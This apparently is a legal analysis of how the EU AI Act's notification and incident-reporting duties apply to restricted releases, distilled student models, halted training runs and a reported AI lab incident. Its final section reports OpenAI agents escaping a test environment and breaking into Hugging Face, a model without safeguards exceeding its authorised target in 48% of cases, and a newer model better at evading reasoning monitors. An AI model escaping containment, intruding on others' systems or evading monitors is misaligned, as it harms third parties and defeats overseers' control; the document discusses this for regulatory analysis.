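In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. Supplying a single customer in the EU is enough to place a model on the market there, even if access is restricted. Calling the model a "preview" does not change this if the organisations used it for their own work.

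The civil-society letter that Uuk summarises names Mythos as the leading example of models that acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities this year. Such a model can also help defenders find flaws in their own software, and giving defenders early access for that purpose counts as supply.

Whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market therefore depends on where the organisations used it and what their contracts allowed:

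| Who had access | On the EU market? |
|---|---|
| A company in the EU that used the model to check its own software | Yes, from the first day of access |
| An American company that could give its engineers in Munich access | Probably, unless the contract clearly excluded use in the EU |
| An American company that used the model only in the United States to check software it sells in Europe | Probably not, because the model is not part of the software |
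| A public authority that only tested the model's safety | Probably not, because the authority was evaluating the model and not using it as a customer |

The third row matters because many large software companies sell in Europe. The Commission's rule on models that reach the EU inside another company's product applies when that company builds the model into an AI system. An American company that uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its software, fixes the flaw and ships the corrected program has not built the model into anything. Someone could argue that checking the software was essential to supplying it, but the model is no longer needed once the program is finished.

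European authorities may have been among the last to get access to a model of this kind. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (10 September 2026) reports a delay of months. By that date Anthropic's most powerful model may have been a successor to Mythos Preview, so the delay is not firm evidence about Mythos Preview.

A delay of that kind would not in itself show that Anthropic had broken the Act. The Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report when it places a model on the market, but not the model itself. The Commission can demand access under Article 92, but it has had that power only since August 2026. If the EU body used the model to protect its own computer networks, Anthropic had supplied it for use in the EU, and the model was on the market by that date at the latest.

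Anthropic's training compute for Mythos Preview is not public, but a total below 10^25 FLOP would be surprising. If any organisation used the model in the EU, Anthropic had to give notice under every reading of Article 52, and the readings differ only on the deadline. Under the release-only reading, Anthropic had two weeks from the first access in the EU. Under the other two, the two weeks started when Anthropic knew the model would cross the threshold, but under the plan-based reading this applies only if an EU release was already a real possibility by then.

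If nobody used the model in the EU, the release-only reading requires no notice, but the universal reading still does. Under the plan-based reading, the duty would depend on Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic would have to notify if it was restricting the model while it worked on safeguards for a wider launch, because it would still be working towards a release, but not if it had decided never to sell the model in Europe.

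It also matters whether Mythos Preview shares a pre-training run with another Claude model. If it does, and the other model is on sale in the EU, Mythos Preview belongs to a model already on the market, and limiting who can use this version changes very little. Otherwise, the case depends on which organisations have access and where their staff used the model. Anthropic has this information, and as a signatory it should have sent a Model Report by the first day of access in the EU.

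### A parent model that the company keeps and a student that it sells

Suppose a company in California trains a parent model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and never offers it to anyone. It uses the parent's outputs to train a smaller student model from scratch, and sells the student in the EU. The student has 10^11 parameters and trains on 8 × 10^12 tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The count for the student excludes the computation used to train the parent but should include the computation the parent performed for the student's training. That amount depends on the method. In one method, the parent generates text that the company adds to the student's training data. In another, the parent processes all of the student's training data and calculates the probability of each possible next token, and the student is trained to match those probabilities. The second method gives the student more information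 about each token but uses the parent far more.

With 5 × 10^11 active parameters, the parent uses about 10^12 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. If it writes 2 × 10^12 tokens of private training text in the first method, the totals are:

| Computation | Parent writes text | Parent supplies probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Running the parent | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
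| Training the parent | Left out | Left out |
| Student's total | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.28 × 10^25 |

The same student is below the threshold with one method and above it with the other. The European Commission's examples do not mention probabilities, but its exclusion covers only the computation used to *train* a parent, and its general rule is to count everything that contributes to the student's capabilities. A company that left out the 8 × 10^24 would have to explain why the parent's calculations, which the student learned from directly, did not contribute.

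With the first method, the company does not have to give notice of the student model. It has to meet the ordinary duties in Articles 53 and 54, but it has to assess systemic risk only if the student matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it. The parent, at six times the threshold, is then the only model clearly in the systemic-risk category, and nobody outside the company can use it.

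The student is a separate model because it went through its own large training run, so selling it does not automatically place the parent on the market. The Commission could still argue that the parent was placed on the market under the ninth example in its Guidelines, which covers internal processes that are essential for providing a product to third parties. The company could not have made this student without the parent, the argument would go, whereas the coding model in the earlier example only helped engineers work faster.

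The company has two good replies. First, the student runs without the parent once training is over, so the parent was essential for making the product but not for providing it. Second, if the company used the parent only in California, it never supplied the parent on the EU market, which Article 3(9) requires. The third draft of the Code fits this view, since it only called for signatories to consider notifying such models.

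These replies are convincing if the company stopped using the parent when it finished the student. They are less convincing if the parent generates new training data every month to update the student. They fail if the product passes difficult questions to the parent, because European customers are then using the parent itself. The company's records of when and why it ran the parent would therefore determine whether the parent is on the market.

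If it is not, the release-only reading requires no notice, and the plan-based reading requires none unless the company seriously considered selling the parent in the EU. The universal reading still requires notice. Under the first two readings, a developer could keep its largest model for itself, sell student models trained on that model's text, and never have to notify the Commission of either.

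This arrangement may become common. Pistillo cites Anthropic's statement that it uses existing Claude models to help develop new ones, and notes that the Code's Safety and Security chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A parent model that improves its successors could have that ability, but the signatory's duty to assess it still depends on whether the signatory is the parent's provider.

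### A training run stopped at 15% of its planned size

A company plans a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it intends to sell in the EU. It stops the run at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, after just under nine days on the 20,000-chip cluster from the dated example. The company keeps the weights and has released nothing.

This model is below the threshold, not on the market, and not a version of any earlier model. Like the company that cancelled at 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, its developer owed a notice under the plan-based and universal readings but not under the release-only one. The systemic-risk duties never begin unless the model is exceptionally capable for its size.

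The outcome could change if the board had released the chips for only the first 6 × 10^24 FLOP and planned to decide on the rest after seeing the training results. The company's position would then be much like that of the company with an option on more chips, and the Commission would ask whether the review was a real decision or a formality. A signed contract for two months of computing power would be strong evidence that the company expected to continue.

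If the company fine-tunes the weights with another 10^24 FLOP and sells the result in the EU, total training compute is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then has the duties in Articles 53 and 54 for general-purpose models, but no systemic-risk duties. If it sent a notice before the run, it should tell the AI Office that the forecast was wrong, so that the Commission does not treat the released model as one with systemic risk. If it never sent a notice, releasing a smaller model does not excuse the earlier failure to notify.

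The company could also publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. Because the model is below the threshold, the company could use the open-source exemption, which would not have covered the planned model. It would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. That summary may take some work if the run stopped unexpectedly and nobody recorded which data the model had seen.

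The developer could also sell the weights to a competitor that wants to finish the training. Suppose the seller used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the buyer adds 5 × 10^24. The buyer has added more than a third of the original computation, so it becomes the provider of the modified model if it places that model on the EU market. It also has to count the seller's computation because it started from existing weights. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the buyer may have to notify the Commission even though neither company used more than 10^25 on its own.

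The seller may have placed the unfinished model on the market by selling it to a buyer in the EU. The Blue Guide requires a finished product, so the seller could argue that the model was still in manufacture. But it seems better to treat the weights as finished for that sale, because the buyer paid for them as they were and the seller had no plans to improve them. The contract should state how much computation the seller used, because the buyer needs that figure to work out its own total.

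### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. At least one unreleased model took part, the internal research model that Andrš described.

The incident raises the separate questions of whether OpenAI owed a notice for the research model and whether it had to report the intrusion. The first depends on how much computation was used to train the model, which run it came from and whether OpenAI planned to release it, none of which OpenAI is reported to have disclosed. If the model came from the same run as a product on sale in the EU, OpenAI needed only the notice for that run. If it was a separate model above the threshold that OpenAI never meant to sell, only the universal reading clearly requires a notice.

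The incident report matters more in practice because the Commission is already asking about it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. But the research exemption in Article 2(8) covers only testing done before a model reaches the market, so it does not apply when a company tests a model it already sells.

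Companies test released models under conditions customers never see. In an evaluation based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, without its normal production safeguards. The model went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with none for GPT-6 Astra. On the Commission's reading of the Act, removing the safeguards does not create a new model, so GPT-5.6 Sol stays on the market while OpenAI tests it.

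The same reasoning applies to the research model if it shares a pre-training run with a released one. OpenAI would then be its provider on every reading and could not rely on Article 2(8). If the research model came from a separate run, OpenAI has a much better case that its duty to report incidents did not cover it, at least on the release-only reading. OpenAI would still have to consider any released models that took part.

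An intrusion of this kind probably counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's Guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" among serious incidents and specifically mention cyberattacks. They also apply the Act's definition of a serious incident to general-purpose models, although that definition refers to AI systems. A company outside the Code would therefore have a weaker argument after a theft of weights, but a court could still prefer the Act's narrower wording.

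The Guidelines explain that such breaches matter partly because of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Although a company could argue that the Commission had in mind attacks on a model rather than attacks by one, a model that breaks into another company's computers is directly relevant to that duty. The Commission also expected a report on the RubyGems incident, which was of the same kind.

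By signing the Code, OpenAI committed to submitting a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. It almost certainly knew about this commitment. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that the company outlined at the end of July how it was aligning its safety, security and transparency work with the Code.

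The public record does not make clear whether OpenAI filed such a report about Hugging Face. The documents it voluntarily gave the AI Office did not necessarily include one. In November the Commission asked about the number of incidents, which suggests that it did not have a complete account, though it may only have wanted to check what it had received.

The date of any report affects OpenAI's risk of a fine, because the intrusion happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. If OpenAI reported late but still in July, the Commission would have difficulty fining it for the delay. If OpenAI had still not reported on 2 August, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing and that its new powers applied.

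EU officials have so far treated safety inside the laboratory as part of a provider's duties. According to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first information requests included, among other things, a question about whether models run in environments they cannot escape. A company cannot answer that fully by describing only the products it sells, because models often run in test environments before anyone decides whether to release them.

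Virkkunen has also warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. The November questions also cover reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. OpenAI's own tests are consistent with those reports. Mowshowitz quotes its finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A developer that cannot reliably see what a model is doing during an evaluation may learn too late that it has an incident to report.
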